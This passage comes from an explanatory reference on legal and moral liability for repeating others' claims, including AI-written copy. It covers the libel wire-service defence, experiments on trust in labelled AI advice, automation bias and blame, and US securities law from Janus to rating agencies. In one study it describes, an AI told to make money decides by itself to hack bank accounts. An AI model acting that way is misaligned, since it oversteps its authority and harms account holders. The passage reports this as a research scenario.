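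The reasoning is clearest in *Appleby v. Daily Hampshire Gazette* (1985), decided by the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts. Kenneth Appleby, who had been convicted of kidnapping and rape, filed about 94 lawsuits over reports that police were searching his property for bodies. The police found none. Four of the newspapers he sued had reprinted stories from the Associated Press and United Press International. A private person suing for libel in Massachusetts has to prove at least negligence, and the court held that a newspaper isn't ordinarily negligent when it relies on a reputable news agency.

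The judges reasoned that no newspaper could verify every agency story and still publish promptly. If verification were required, small papers would have to stick to local news, while richer competitors could afford to check stories or fight lawsuits. Appleby answered that the four papers were close to his home and could easily have checked. The judges rejected this as well, because editors would have to guess which stories a court would later consider easy to verify, and might drop some out of caution.

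This is far more generous than the rule for lawyers, who must look up a case even if a trusted colleague supplied it. But a newspaper may be negligent if it prints a story without checking it when the story is inherently improbable, or when the newspaper knows or should know other facts that cast doubt on it. How easy the story was to check may then matter. An industry's habit of not checking is relevant but doesn't settle whether the newspaper was negligent.

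The Digital Media Law Project warns newspapers that they will probably lose the defence if they rewrite an agency story. The judges in *Appleby*, however, saw no difference between reprinting a story word for word and restating it accurately.

The defence can apply even when the agency did not do the reporting itself. *Newspaper escapes liability over wire service story*, from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, describes a case in which the Detroit Free Press took an article from a wire service, which had taken it from the San Jose Mercury News. The court accepted the defence. The Free Press had good reason to trust the wire service, but the article was only as reliable as the Mercury News's reporting.

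### Would the defence cover an agency's AI copy?

Suppose a major agency uses a language model to write a story that falsely accuses a builder of fraud, and doesn't tell its customers that a model wrote it. A newspaper that reprints the story would probably be protected. The defence depends on what the newspaper knew or should have known, and a fluent story from a reputable agency gives it no reason for doubt. The builder could still sue the agency.

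The newspaper's position would change if it learned that the agency published AI copy without editing it, because *Appleby* treats that sort of outside fact as a reason to check. Unfortunately, this means a newspaper may be safer if it doesn't ask. A court could reduce the incentive not to ask by holding that a newspaper *should* know how its main suppliers work.

"Heat Index" would be a harder case. If it had falsely claimed that a Chicago restaurant had poisoned its customers, the Sun-Times could say that it didn't know the claim was false and hadn't changed the text. But King Features is best known for comics and columns, and a summer guide isn't daily news. *Appleby* protected newspapers that needed to publish quickly, whereas Buscaglia had assembled the supplement three months before it appeared. An accusation of poisoning would also stand out in a summer guide, and the Sun-Times couldn't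 excuse itself by saying that nobody had read the page, because the test includes what it should have noticed.

### The case for and against extending it

The defence could be extended to all AI copy from reputable suppliers, including features and copy the supplier labels as AI-written. The best argument for this is cost. If 200 newspapers each spend $100 checking the same story, they spend $20,000, while the agency could check it once for $100 and correct it for everyone. Small newspapers have even less time to check than they did in 1985. The person libelled still has a claim against the agency, where the error began.

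But agencies earned their reputations when reporters and editors produced their copy. If a model now writes it and nobody edits it, the old reputation isn't good evidence about the new product. A claim against the supplier is also worthless if the supplier has no money. King Features belongs to Hearst, which had revenue of $13 billion in 2024, but two people with a language model could set up a news agency. The 1811 objection also applies, since a publisher could buy damaging stories from such an agency and then say it had trusted the agency.

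The cost argument is strong only if the agency actually checks the copy. It would therefore be reasonable to protect newspapers that reprint AI copy if the agency has confirmed that an editor reviewed it, and if they credit the agency so that readers and victims know where it came from. Newspapers would need to add one question to the contract, and its wording would matter. If the Sun-Times had asked whether King Features allowed AI, King Features would have given a reassuring no. The Sun-Times would have learned more by asking for the name of whoever edited the supplement.

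None of this would help a journalist who repeats an accusation that an AI assistant attributes to the BBC. If the BBC never published it, the journalist has repeated a chatbot's claim rather than reprinted an item from a reputable agency. In lawsuits against AI developers, courts may decide what the chatbot's maker owes the victim, but the journalist could have found the problem by looking for the story on the BBC's website.

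## Experiments on who gets the blame for AI advice

When Ipsos asked British adults who should be held responsible for mistakes in AI news summaries, their answers depended a good deal on how the question was worded. Experiments can tell us more, because researchers change one detail of a story, such as whether advice came from a person or a language model, and see whether people's judgements change.

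In the care-home example, the bank's name could make people more likely to believe the debt figure, make the adviser less likely to check it, and move blame from the adviser to the bank once the figure proved false. Each effect needs its own evidence, since an adviser might believe the bank and still check the accounts, or skip the check and get all the blame anyway. Researchers have some evidence that a label can raise belief, although the label they tested named a type of source and not an organisation. They have also studied blame, mostly by comparing human advisers with AI ones. There is almost no research on whether a respected name reduces checking.

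### What an "expert" label adds to the same text

A bank's research note has both the bank's name and its writing style. Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *Trustworthy FinAInce*, varied the two separately. They had a language model give advice on eight personal money problems, such as credit card debt. After checking the answers, they rewrote each one in both the measured tone of a certified financial planner and the chatty tone of an online forum, keeping the facts, numbers, main reasoning and recommendation the same.

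Then 285 US adults each rated four pieces of advice on seven-point scales. One group saw correct labels ("AI", "expert" or "online community"), another saw no labels, and a third saw wrong labels, so some people read the model's text labelled "expert".

Compared with no label, the expert label raised ratings of the source's knowledge by 0.225 standard deviations, the advice's overall quality by 0.248 and willingness to follow it by 0.210. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.225 means that about 59% of people who saw the label rated the source's knowledge above the no-label average. Trust rose by 0.176, which is too little to rule out chance. The AI label made no clear difference to any of these ratings.

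The "online community" label raised willingness to follow the advice by 0.189, almost as much as the expert label did. Some of the expert label's effect may therefore have come from suggesting that the advice came from people, expert or not. But only the expert label clearly made the source seem more knowledgeable.

Style mattered at least as much. Compared with the model's own style, the planner's style raised ratings of the advice's clarity and fit by 0.334 standard deviations and lowered worries about harm by 0.245. When people ranked all three versions of an answer without labels, 47.8% put the planner's style first and 20.7% put the model's first. A language model that writes like a planner could therefore gain much of a planner's credibility without the qualification. Similarly, removing a bank's logo from a well-written note would leave some of its authority.

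*How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), by the same researchers, looks specifically at the model's text. Under an expert label, its ratings for quality and for fit with the person's situation were each 0.47 standard deviations higher than with no label. Readers also noticed more differences between the styles under an AI label than under an expert one. The researchers suggest that an AI label may encourage scrutiny and an expert label deference, which would matter a great deal for organisations that publish AI text under their own names. The evidence for this is weak, because the comparison was only descriptive and a formal test in *Trustworthy FinAInce* found no sign that a label's effect depended on the style. The two papers describe the same number of people and the same scenarios, so they appear to analyse a single experiment and shouldn't count as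 two confirmations.

All the advice in this experiment was sound, so the results can't show whether an expert label makes people believe a false figure. They also can't show whether a famous bank's name would have more effect than the words "certified financial planner". The researchers measured what people thought of the advice, but not whether they tried to verify it.

### Automation bias

Research on *automation bias* is more directly about checking. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), a study of AI-assisted scientific writing, distinguishes errors of commission, in which people accept a false output, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the system did not flag it. An adviser who repeats the wrong debt figure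 makes an error of commission. An adviser who did not notice that the model's summary left out a lawsuit against the care-home company would be making an error of omission.

Researchers can measure the bias by asking people for a judgement before they see the machine's output. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), on AI advice to pathologists, describes the usual test, which counts how often a person who was right at first switches to the machine's wrong answer. The count excludes people who would have made the mistake anyway.

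The effect can be large even among professionals. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Twelve of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), wrong suggestions cut the inexperienced readers' share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8%. The very experienced readers' share fell less, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

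Those radiologists had the evidence in front of them, but an adviser has to find the company's accounts, and even a small effort seems to put people off. *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggested annotations. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra work, and when they had a favourable attitude to AI. Both results fit the checking model at the start of this reference, in which people check less when checking takes more effort or when they think an error is unlikely.

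But automation bias is not inevitable. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks that suited their work, whereas five of the nine tested online workers with no stake in the answer or knowledge of the subject. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people from West Point, the US military academy, with the general public on an identification task. On easy items where the AI was wrong, the odds of following it were about 61% lower for West Point participants, after adjustment for differences such as age and trust in AI. The size of this advantage is uncertain, with a plausible range of 19% to 81%.

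Advisers and lawyers might also do better than online volunteers because their jobs depend on it. Yet the lawyers in *Lacey* had good reason to look up the 27 citations, and none of them looked up every one. Each believed that somebody else had done it or would do it. A person working alone with a machine can't believe that, and most automation-bias experiments don't include this possibility.

These experiments also don't show whether an institution's name makes the bias worse. The nearest evidence comes from a study of "human" and "AI" labels. Gaube and colleagues gave participants advice written by people, but told them that some of it came from an AI. According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, wrong advice made participants less accurate whichever label it had. If the same were true of organisations, a famous bank's mistake would mislead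 advisers no more than an unknown firm's. But an adviser can infer much less about a source's record from a "human" or "AI" label than from the name of a bank they have used for twenty years.

How much people say they trust AI advice is also a poor measure of how well they check it. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) compared two versions of an AI model, one of which worked as an agent. Physicians wrongly distrusted correct output in 4.6% of cases with the agent and 52.9% with the other version. They trusted incorrect output at similar rates, 23.9% with the agent and 27.4% with the other version. An organisation that measured only how readily people accepted correct answers would think the agent had solved the problem, although the physicians were hardly any better at rejecting incorrect ones.

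### Punishing people who follow selfish advice

In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) let people punish each other with real money to see whether advice excuses the person who follows it. They first collected advice from 51 people and from GPT-4. Another 60 people then chose between keeping 100 points, worth £4, and keeping 60 while a carbon-offset scheme received 40. Before choosing, some read advice to be selfish, some read advice to be generous, and some read none.

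Finally, 633 US adults judged these choices. For each choice, they could spend up to 20 of their own points on punishment, and each point spent took three points from the decision-maker. The researchers carried out one decision for a tenth of the judges, which gave the judges a reason to take the task seriously.

| What the selfish person had read | Average points spent on punishment |
|---|---|
| No advice | 5.41 |
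| Advice to be selfish, from a human | 4.35 |
| Advice to be selfish, from an AI | 4.33 |
| Advice to be generous, from a human | 6.21 |
| Advice to be generous, from an AI | 6.03 |

Following selfish advice reduced people's punishment by about a fifth, whether the advice came from a human or an AI. Leib and colleagues had expected people who followed a human to be punished less, because a human adviser can share the blame. The difference between the two punishments (4.35 and 4.33) was negligible, and the data are precise enough to make a difference of more than about a third of a point unlikely.

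The judges also divided responsibility on a scale from 0 (the decision-maker was fully responsible) to 100 (the adviser was). When the decision-maker followed selfish advice, the average was 37.79 for a human adviser and 35.74 for an AI. The judges assigned slightly more responsibility to a human adviser than to an AI, but held the decision-maker mainly responsible in both cases. The difference explained about 0.2% of the variation in answers (a partial eta squared of .002). The analysis was also exploratory, so another experiment would need to confirm the result.

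The experiment's design may partly explain this mismatch between responsibility and punishment. The judges could assign responsibility to the adviser but could fine only the decision-maker, even if they thought the human adviser deserved more of the blame. By contrast, the client could sue both the adviser and the bank over the care-home figure.

The decision-makers also knew they were being selfish, and nobody had deceived them. A financial adviser who repeats a false figure usually believes it and has failed to check it. People may well judge such carelessness differently from greed.

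### How a longer chain dilutes blame

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, studied a chain with more parties. In five experiments, they asked people in Britain and the US to rate how much each party had caused a bank hack and how much it was to blame. The first experiment had 50 participants and the others about 160 each. Participants rated each party on a separate scale from 0 to 100, so blaming one more did not require blaming another less.

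In the basic story, a user asks an AI to make money, and the AI decides to hack bank accounts. When the second experiment repeated this story, participants gave the AI an average blame rating of 73.7 and the user 49.7. When the user ordered the hacking, the AI's rating fell to 47.4 and the user's rose to 86.7. Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so that an AI asked a person to make money and the person decided to hack the banks. The person's rating was about 94 and the AI's about 25, so participants blamed a human more than an AI for the same decision.

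The fourth experiment added the company that had developed the AI. The company had either skipped its safety tests or ignored their results, and participants gave it a large share of the causal responsibility. They rated the AI about as responsible as before but the user less so, especially when the user had asked only for money. This is surprising because the user in that version had also left the AI unsupervised, which should have made them seem more responsible.

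Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding a human party changes only how people judge the other humans. But their fifth experiment suggests that the number of parties may matter whether or not they are human. Describing the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out, lowered the user's blame from 49.7 to 28.2, although the user's actions were the same.

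This is what we would expect from Thompson's problem of many hands. An adviser who says that the figure came from a bank, which used one company's model and another's database, may seem less blameworthy than one who says only "I got it wrong", even if neither checked the figure. The experiments don't test this directly, because they concern hacking and compare groups recruited separately. They also don't show whether the users had a duty to check the AI's actions.

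### When an AI corrects the adviser

In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) tested whether clients give an AI credit for catching a human adviser's mistake. Each of 157 participants played a student planning a timetable, who could not check the rules and depended on an academic adviser. In half of the versions, the adviser missed an invalid course. Either the adviser later found the mistake in a rule book, or an AI found it, automatically or at the adviser's request. Every student ended up with a valid timetable.

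The mistakes still reduced trust in the adviser. When no AI was involved, the adviser's trustworthiness score averaged 84.6 out of 100 without a mistake and 63.9 with one. When the adviser had asked the AI to check, the averages were 83.3 and 67.3. The mistakes explained between 4% and 15% of the variation in each measure of trust and of willingness to use the adviser again (an eta squared of .04 to .15). Trust in the AI did not rise when it caught the mistake.

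A mistake may have reduced willingness to use the adviser again a little less when an AI was involved. On a seven-point scale, willingness fell by about 2.0 points without an AI, 1.2 when the adviser called on the AI and 0.6 when the AI intervened automatically. But these differences could be due to chance, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was too small to rule out modest effects.

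The researchers interpret the results as a sign that people still hold the human adviser responsible. They did not ask about responsibility, though, and people can lose trust in someone without blaming them. A client might stop using an adviser who makes mistakes without thinking the adviser should be held responsible for them.

The experiment doesn't test Elish's moral crumple zone, because the adviser made the mistake and the AI was always right. A fairer test would have the AI make the mistake and the adviser pass it on. Still, an adviser who caught a bank's error in time might worry about a similar reaction, since a client who sees the correction also learns that something went wrong.

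### What mock jurors think of doctors who use AI

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked US adults to imagine being jurors in a case about a cancer patient. In each version of the case, a hospital's AI recommended either a standard or an unusual dose of a drug, the doctor followed or rejected the recommendation, and the patient was harmed. Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was, from 1 to 7.

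Doctors who accepted a recommendation of standard care scored 5.77, against 3.87 for those who rejected it, a large difference of 1.14 standard deviations. But the doctors who rejected standard care also gave an unusual dose, so this comparison mixes the effect of rejecting the advice with the effect of the dose. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose isolates the effect of the AI's support. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with data from 2023, which allows the same comparison three years later.

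| Year and dose given | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, standard | 5.77 | 4.55 | 1.22 |
| 2020, unusual | 5.09 | 3.87 | 1.22 |
| 2023, standard | 5.45 | 5.03 | 0.42 |
| 2023, unusual | 5.16 | 4.74 | 0.42 |

The AI's support made the doctor seem more reasonable whichever dose they gave, but the effect was only about a third as large in 2023. People may have become less impressed by AI, or the two samples may have differed in other ways. The two studies together used answers from more than 2,500 Americans, so the basic effect is probably real. Tacconelli and colleagues also surveyed 248 German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts. The physicians too rated a doctor who accepted standard advice as more reasonable than one who rejected it, by 6.03 to 5.31.

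In every version, the AI was the hospital's own routine system, so some of the AI's protective effect may have come from the hospital's endorsement. The researchers couldn't measure how much because they never varied that endorsement.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment from the same year in which more than 1,300 people, acting as jurors, judged a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. The percentages here come from *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, a blog post by AZmed, a company that sells AI for radiology. When the radiologist had missed a brain bleed, 72.9% of jurors sided against the radiologist if the AI had caught it, and 50.0% did if the AI had missed it too. For a missed lung cancer, the figures were 78.7% and 63.5%. When the AI had caught the brain bleed, telling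 jurors how often its warnings were false alarms reduced the share siding against the radiologist from 72.9% to 48.8%.

These results may discourage firms from using software to check claims. A bank that runs a fact-checker and ignores its warning about the debt figure could look worse than a bank that never ran one. If the radiology results carry over, the bank would also benefit from recording how often the warnings are wrong, because a court that knows a tool raises many false alarms may more easily understand why an analyst ignored one.

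Evidence of a human check also seems to reduce blame. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes a follow-up with 282 mock jurors. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% found the radiologist at fault for missing a brain bleed after reading the scan once, and 53% after reading it twice. The patient suffered the same injury either way. Treating someone who tried harder more leniently seems fair, but the result could also encourage firms to record a second reading that nobody takes seriously.

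People in these studies read a short scenario alone and gave a rating, whereas real jurors hear rival experts and argue with each other. The doctors in the scenarios could also judge the patient's file or scan for themselves. An adviser who repeats a debt figure without opening the accounts hasn't judged it independently, so the protection doctors got for following the AI may not extend to the adviser.

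### An experiment that would measure checking

None of these experiments varied an institution's name and then measured whether the person passing on the claim checked it. A search found no experiment that did this, though one may exist.

It would not be hard to test whether an organisation's name affects how carefully people check a claim before passing it on. Researchers could pay financial advisers to write letters to clients, each based on ten short research notes. Two of the ten would contain a false debt figure, which the advisers could check by clicking through to the company's accounts. Each note would be randomly assigned the name of a well-known bank, the name of an unknown firm or no name, with the rest of the text unchanged. Software would record whether the adviser opened the accounts, how long they kept them open and whether they corrected the figure. The researchers could also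 tell some advisers that a language model had drafted the notes.

Suppose advisers open the accounts for 60% of the unknown firm's notes and 50% of the bank's. If each adviser handled only one note, the researchers would need nearly 400 advisers for each name to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Professionals are hard to recruit, and giving each adviser ten notes would considerably reduce the number needed.

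The design could also show why a name reduces checking. The researchers would tell some advisers at the start that two in ten notes are wrong, whoever published them. If these advisers still checked the bank's notes less, they might be expecting the bank to take the blame, since a belief that the bank makes fewer errors would not easily explain the difference. To test that, the researchers could deduct the whole penalty for a false figure from some advisers' pay and tell others that the bank would cover half.

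A separate group could then judge the advisers. As in the experiment by Leib and colleagues, these judges would spend their own money to punish, but they could punish the bank as well as the adviser. Varying the bank's name and whether the adviser had opened the accounts would show whether a respected name shifts blame, and whether it still does when the adviser skipped an easy check.

Choosing the bank's name is the difficult part. Putting false figures under a real bank's name could mislead participants and harm the bank, so the researchers would need its permission and would have to correct the figures afterwards. An invented bank avoids this but has no reputation. The researchers could give it one by first having advisers work through twenty accurate notes from it, although that is a much shorter record than King Features' forty years with the Inquirer.

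## US securities law on passing on another's statement

Since the 1930s, US courts have had to decide when people who sell or recommend investments may trust statements that somebody else wrote. Suppose a bank's language model drafts a forecast that the care-home company's earnings will rise by 40% next year, citing a new government contract that doesn't exist. Nobody at the bank notices the error, the bank publishes the forecast, and the adviser emails it to 200 clients. The adviser's liability depends a good deal on what they knew, and the rules are stricter if the company is using the forecast to sell new bonds.

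The SEC's main anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, has three parts. Part (b) prohibits "making" an untrue statement of material fact in connection with buying or selling securities. Parts (a) and (c) prohibit schemes and practices that defraud people. All three require *scienter*, which means an intent to deceive or, in most courts, recklessness. Both the SEC and investors can sue under the rule, but investors must also show that they relied on the deception.

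### Who "makes" a statement

The leading case on part (b) is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Janus Capital Group, Inc. v. First Derivative Traders* (2011). The prospectuses of the Janus mutual funds suggested that the funds' managers would curb *market timing*, a way of profiting from out-of-date fund prices at other investors' expense. New York's attorney general alleged that the Janus group had secretly allowed market timing. Investors withdrew their money, and shares in the group's parent company fell by nearly 25%. The parent's shareholders sued both the parent and its subsidiary, Janus Capital Management, which ran the funds and had helped to prepare the prospectuses.

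They lost by five votes to four. The majority held that the maker of a statement is whoever has "ultimate authority" over its content and over whether and how to communicate it. A legally separate entity with its own board owned the funds and had issued the prospectuses. The majority compared the management company to a speechwriter, who may draft every word of a speech but doesn't decide what the speaker says.

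The US government argued that "make" should include "create", so that investors could also sue someone who supplied false information for another to publish, but the majority rejected this. In the care-home example, the bank decides whether to publish the forecast, so the model's developer doesn't "make" it.

If the adviser emails the forecast to a client under the bank's name, the bank is almost certainly its only maker, because the court treats attribution as "strong evidence" of who made a statement. But an adviser who writes "we expect earnings to rise by 40%" has made the statement, even though the number came from the bank's model. Naming the source doesn't protect the person who repeats a claim under the repetition rule in libel, but the securities rule gives advisers a reason to credit the bank, which also helps a client to trace the error.

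Justice Breyer, dissenting, thought that several people could make the same statement. Every officer of the Janus funds also worked for the management company. If managers like these fooled a board into publishing a lie, investors might have no claim against either, because the board didn't intend to deceive and the managers didn't "make" the statement. When a language model produces a false statement, normally nobody intended it.

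### Forwarding figures known to be false

Francis Lorenzo was director of investment banking at a small New York brokerage. In early October 2009, his only banking client, Waste2Energy, disclosed that its intellectual property was worthless and that its total assets had been only $370,552. On 14 October, Lorenzo sent two emails to prospective investors, offering them the company's debt and saying it had $10 million in "confirmed assets". His boss had supplied the content and approved the messages, but Lorenzo signed them with his own name and title and invited the recipients to call him with questions.

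The SEC fined Lorenzo $15,000 and barred him from the securities industry for life. He argued that his boss had made the statements. In *Lorenzo v. SEC* (2019; reprinted by Carolina Academic Press, 2020), the Supreme Court assumed this was true but still ruled against him, six to two. It held that someone who sends investors false statements with intent to defraud can violate parts (a) and (c) of the rule, even if someone else made them.

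The managers in *Janus* helped to draft a document that another body issued, whereas Lorenzo sent the figures to investors himself. The majority wrote that *Janus* could still protect a person who neither makes nor disseminates a false statement. But sending a false statement isn't enough on its own for liability. The majority thought it would usually be wrong to hold a mailroom clerk liable, and stressed Lorenzo's senior position and direct contact with investors. Justice Thomas replied in dissent that a secretary told to send the same message from her own account would be in exactly Lorenzo's position. A secretary who had no idea that the figures were false would lack scienter, but the majority didn't resolve the harder case of one who knew and sent them on instructions.

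Knowledge also matters because the SEC can charge someone with aiding a fraud only if somebody else committed one. If the maker honestly believed the statement, there is no fraud to aid. Suppose the adviser discovers that the government contract doesn't exist and emails the forecast anyway. The bank still believes the forecast, so without *Lorenzo* the only dishonest person in the chain might escape liability.

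The decision's limits are still uncertain. The Congressional Research Service's *Lies and Schemes* (2019) notes that the ruling lets investors sue a wider range of people, perhaps including more underwriters. Sidley's *The SEC's Enforcement Action Against Lorenzo* (2019) said it was too soon to tell how courts would treat conduct that wasn't "plainly fraudulent". In *SEC v. Rio Tinto* (2022), a federal appeals court held that a misstatement alone isn't a scheme, and that the SEC must show something more, such as dissemination.

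Rule 10b-5 doesn't punish ordinary carelessness, such as an adviser forwarding the forecast without checking it. It might apply if a client had warned the adviser that the contract was invented and the adviser forwarded the forecast without looking into it, because a court could call that reckless. The SEC can pursue negligence under other provisions, including the law on investment advisers, but clients generally can't use those provisions to recover their losses. They might have a claim for negligent misstatement instead, if the adviser owed them a duty of care like the one S&P owed the Rembrandt investors.

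### What an underwriter must investigate

Congress made the rules stricter for new securities sold to the public. The company selling them (the *issuer*) must file with the SEC a *registration statement* that includes the prospectus investors receive. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue over a material misstatement in the registration statement without proving that anybody meant to deceive them. They can sue the issuer, its directors, the experts named in the statement and the *underwriters* (the investment banks that bring the securities to market).

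Everyone except the issuer can escape liability by showing that they took enough care, but Bracewell's *Section 11 in Review* (2024) points out that they have the burden of proving it. What they must prove depends on who wrote the false passage.

| Defendant | Passage | What the defendant must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Any | Care is no defence |
| Underwriter | Not from an expert | It investigated reasonably, and had reasonable grounds to believe the passage was true and did believe it |
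| Underwriter | From a named expert | It did not believe, and had no reasonable ground to believe, that the passage was untrue |
| Expert | The expert's own | The expert investigated reasonably, and had reasonable grounds to believe the passage was true and did believe it |

An expert is a person "whose profession gives authority to a statement made by him", such as an accountant or an engineer. The issuer must name the expert and file the expert's written consent. Investors can then sue the expert over the passage attributed to the expert. The underwriter can check less because the expert has agreed to be responsible for the checking. Seeing the bank's name on a forecast does not give the adviser that assurance.

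According to GovInfo's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 77k*, underwriters also don't have to investigate statements by officials or extracts from public documents unless they have reason to doubt them. The officials don't have to consent to this or accept liability in return.

If the care-home company put the bank's forecast in a prospectus, the underwriter would have to investigate it unless the bank had agreed to be named as an expert. Asking for the contract would be an obvious step. Section 11 wouldn't normally cover the adviser, who neither underwrote the bonds nor signed the registration statement. But the adviser might be liable under section 12 of the same Act if they earned a commission by using the prospectus to sell the bonds and couldn't show they had taken reasonable care.

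A forecast can be wrong without being misleading, but in *Omnicare* (2015) the Supreme Court held that an opinion in a registration statement can mislead investors by leaving out facts about how the speaker reached it. The Court's example was a company that says it believes it is obeying the law without having consulted a lawyer. Investors who read a bank's forecast might similarly expect that an analyst had looked at the evidence for it.

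### WorldCom and the limits of relying on an auditor

WorldCom, a US telecommunications company, sold $5 billion of bonds in May 2000 and another $11.9 billion a year later. In June 2002 it announced that it had misstated its accounts, and it was bankrupt within a month. Its corrections reduced its net worth from about $50 billion to about minus $20 billion. When investors sued, the underwriters argued that they were entitled to rely on accounts audited by Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's largest accounting firms.

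In *In re Worldcom, Inc. Securities Litigation*, Judge Cote (2004) largely refused to clear the underwriters without a trial. Auditors are experts under section 11, but the judge held that reliance on audited accounts "may not be blind" (quoted by the law firm Proskauer, 2005). An underwriter that sees a red flag has to look further, even if an expert has certified the accounts.

According to the legal study site LSD.Law, one of the alleged red flags was WorldCom's ratio of expenses to revenue. WorldCom reported spending about 43% of its revenue on paying other companies to carry calls and data over their networks, compared with about 47% at its competitor AT&T and 53% at Sprint. The lower ratio didn't prove that the accounts were false, because WorldCom might have been more efficient. But the underwriters could see it without access to WorldCom's internal records, and Cote thought a jury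 should decide whether it ought to have made them suspicious.

The underwriters objected that WorldCom had also deceived its auditor, Andersen. In another opinion, also titled *In re WorldCom, Inc. Securities Litigation*, Cote writes that Andersen announced in August 2001 that it would test the company's capital spending. Six days later, one of the conspirators ordered staff to move $544 million of wrongly recorded costs into ten new accounts. This shows how hard the fraud was to uncover, but it doesn't settle the question under section 11 of whether the underwriters had reason to doubt WorldCom's financial statements.

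The underwriters had less protection for relying on WorldCom's quarterly accounts, because Andersen hadn't audited them. Andersen had only sent the underwriters *comfort letters*, which report limited checks. Cote held that a comfort letter doesn't make accounts an expert's work, so the underwriters had to investigate the quarterly accounts even without red flags. The banks settled for about $6 billion in total, so no jury decided whether they had been careful enough.

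In the care-home example, an underwriter might notice that the bank forecasts 40% growth when competitors expect 5%. That would be a reason to look for the contract even if the bank had consented to be an expert. The use of a language model probably wouldn't be a red flag by itself if analysts had reviewed the draft. An invented source elsewhere in the note would be a red flag, because it suggests that analysts hadn't reviewed it.

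### Why rating agencies refused to be experts

From 1982, the SEC's Rule 436(g) exempted nationally recognised rating agencies from expert liability. An issuer could print a AAA rating in its prospectus, and investors could not sue the agency under section 11 if the rating was careless. Congress repealed the exemption in the Dodd-Frank Act, effective 22 July 2010. Issuers then needed an agency's consent to print its rating, and the main agencies refused to give it.

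Morgan Lewis' *Dodd-Frank Act's Impact on Rating Agencies* (2010) quotes Fitch's argument that ratings rest on predictions that "by their nature cannot be verified as facts". An agency can't verify that a borrower will default, but section 11 would have tested how carefully it made the prediction. For example, the 15% volatility figure in the Rembrandt rating was a claim about the past that S&P could easily have checked.

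The agencies also feared the cost. *Rating Agency Consents and Regulation AB* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2011) quotes two lawyers advising Moody's, who warned that the threat of such lawsuits might leave agencies unable to rate securities at all. The Attorney General answered that the industry had made similar complaints about section 11 before "without factual support". But after WorldCom the agencies had some reason to worry. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agency charges $500,000 to rate a bond issue and sees one chance in 1,000 of having to pay $200 million. The expected cost is $200,000, which it could cover by raising its fee. At one chance in 100, the expected cost is $2 million, four times the fee. An agency unsure of its own error rate might therefore prefer to refuse.

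The refusal immediately stopped public sales of *asset-backed securities*, which are bonds repaid from a pool of loans. SEC rules required the prospectus for such bonds to disclose any rating the sale depended on, and issuers couldn't comply without the agencies' consent. Ford's finance company had to halt a $1.082 billion sale of bonds backed by car loans and wrote to the SEC on the day the repeal took effect.

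SEC staff replied the same day that for six months they would not recommend action against issuers that left the ratings out. Cross (2010) announced the concession to the whole market in *Statement Regarding the Registered Asset-Backed Securities Market*. In November, the SEC's *Ford Motor Credit Company LLC* (2010) extended it "pending further notice". The agencies kept publishing ratings outside the prospectus, where investors could still read them but section 11 didn't apply.

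Massachusetts argued that the SEC should have given the market time to price the new liability, or recognised new agencies willing to accept it. Either might have worked eventually, but companies that needed to borrow that summer would have had to wait. More than eleven years later, Americans for Financial Reform's *Letter Calling on the SEC to Rescind the 2010 Ford Motor Credit* (2022) still asked the SEC to end the concession. Investors can sue an agency for fraud, but they can't make it prove that it was careful. Harrington, of the non-profit Croatan Institute, therefore overstates the concession's effect in arguing that it has shielded agencies from all accountability for many of these ratings.

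### When a company circulates an analyst's report

Companies often send investors favourable research by outside analysts. A company can be responsible for such a report under the *entanglement* test, if it involved itself enough in preparing the report, or under the *adoption* test, if it openly or implicitly endorsed or approved the report after publication.

*Elkind v. Liggett & Myers* (1980) concerned a tobacco company that corrected factual errors in analysts' draft reports but had a policy of not commenting on their earnings forecasts. A federal appeals court held that the company wasn't responsible for the forecasts. The court warned that a company that reviews drafts may imply that what it has reviewed is true, and may then have to correct any mistakes. This gives companies a reason not to review drafts. If the care-home company read the bank's draft and corrected its address but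 overlooked the invented contract, it would be in a worse position than if it hadn't read the draft.

Adoption depends more on how the company presents the report. The *Janus* majority noted that merely hosting a document on a website doesn't adopt it. In its 2008 guidance on company websites, the SEC said that a company that chooses a particular outside article to link to may be signalling that it approves of the content, and that a disclaimer alone won't necessarily protect the company. San Francisco's airport posts rating agencies' reports on its bonds and states that it "neither endorses nor adopts" them. The airport lists reports from several agencies over many years, so it doesn't appear to have picked out the flattering ones, and this probably does more than the disclaimer to show that it hasn't adopted them.

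These tests were developed for companies and reports about them, but a court might reason similarly about the adviser's email. An adviser who sends clients every forecast for the care-home company is mostly distributing research, but one who picks out the most optimistic forecast and adds "this is exactly right" has endorsed it.

### Could a language model be an expert?

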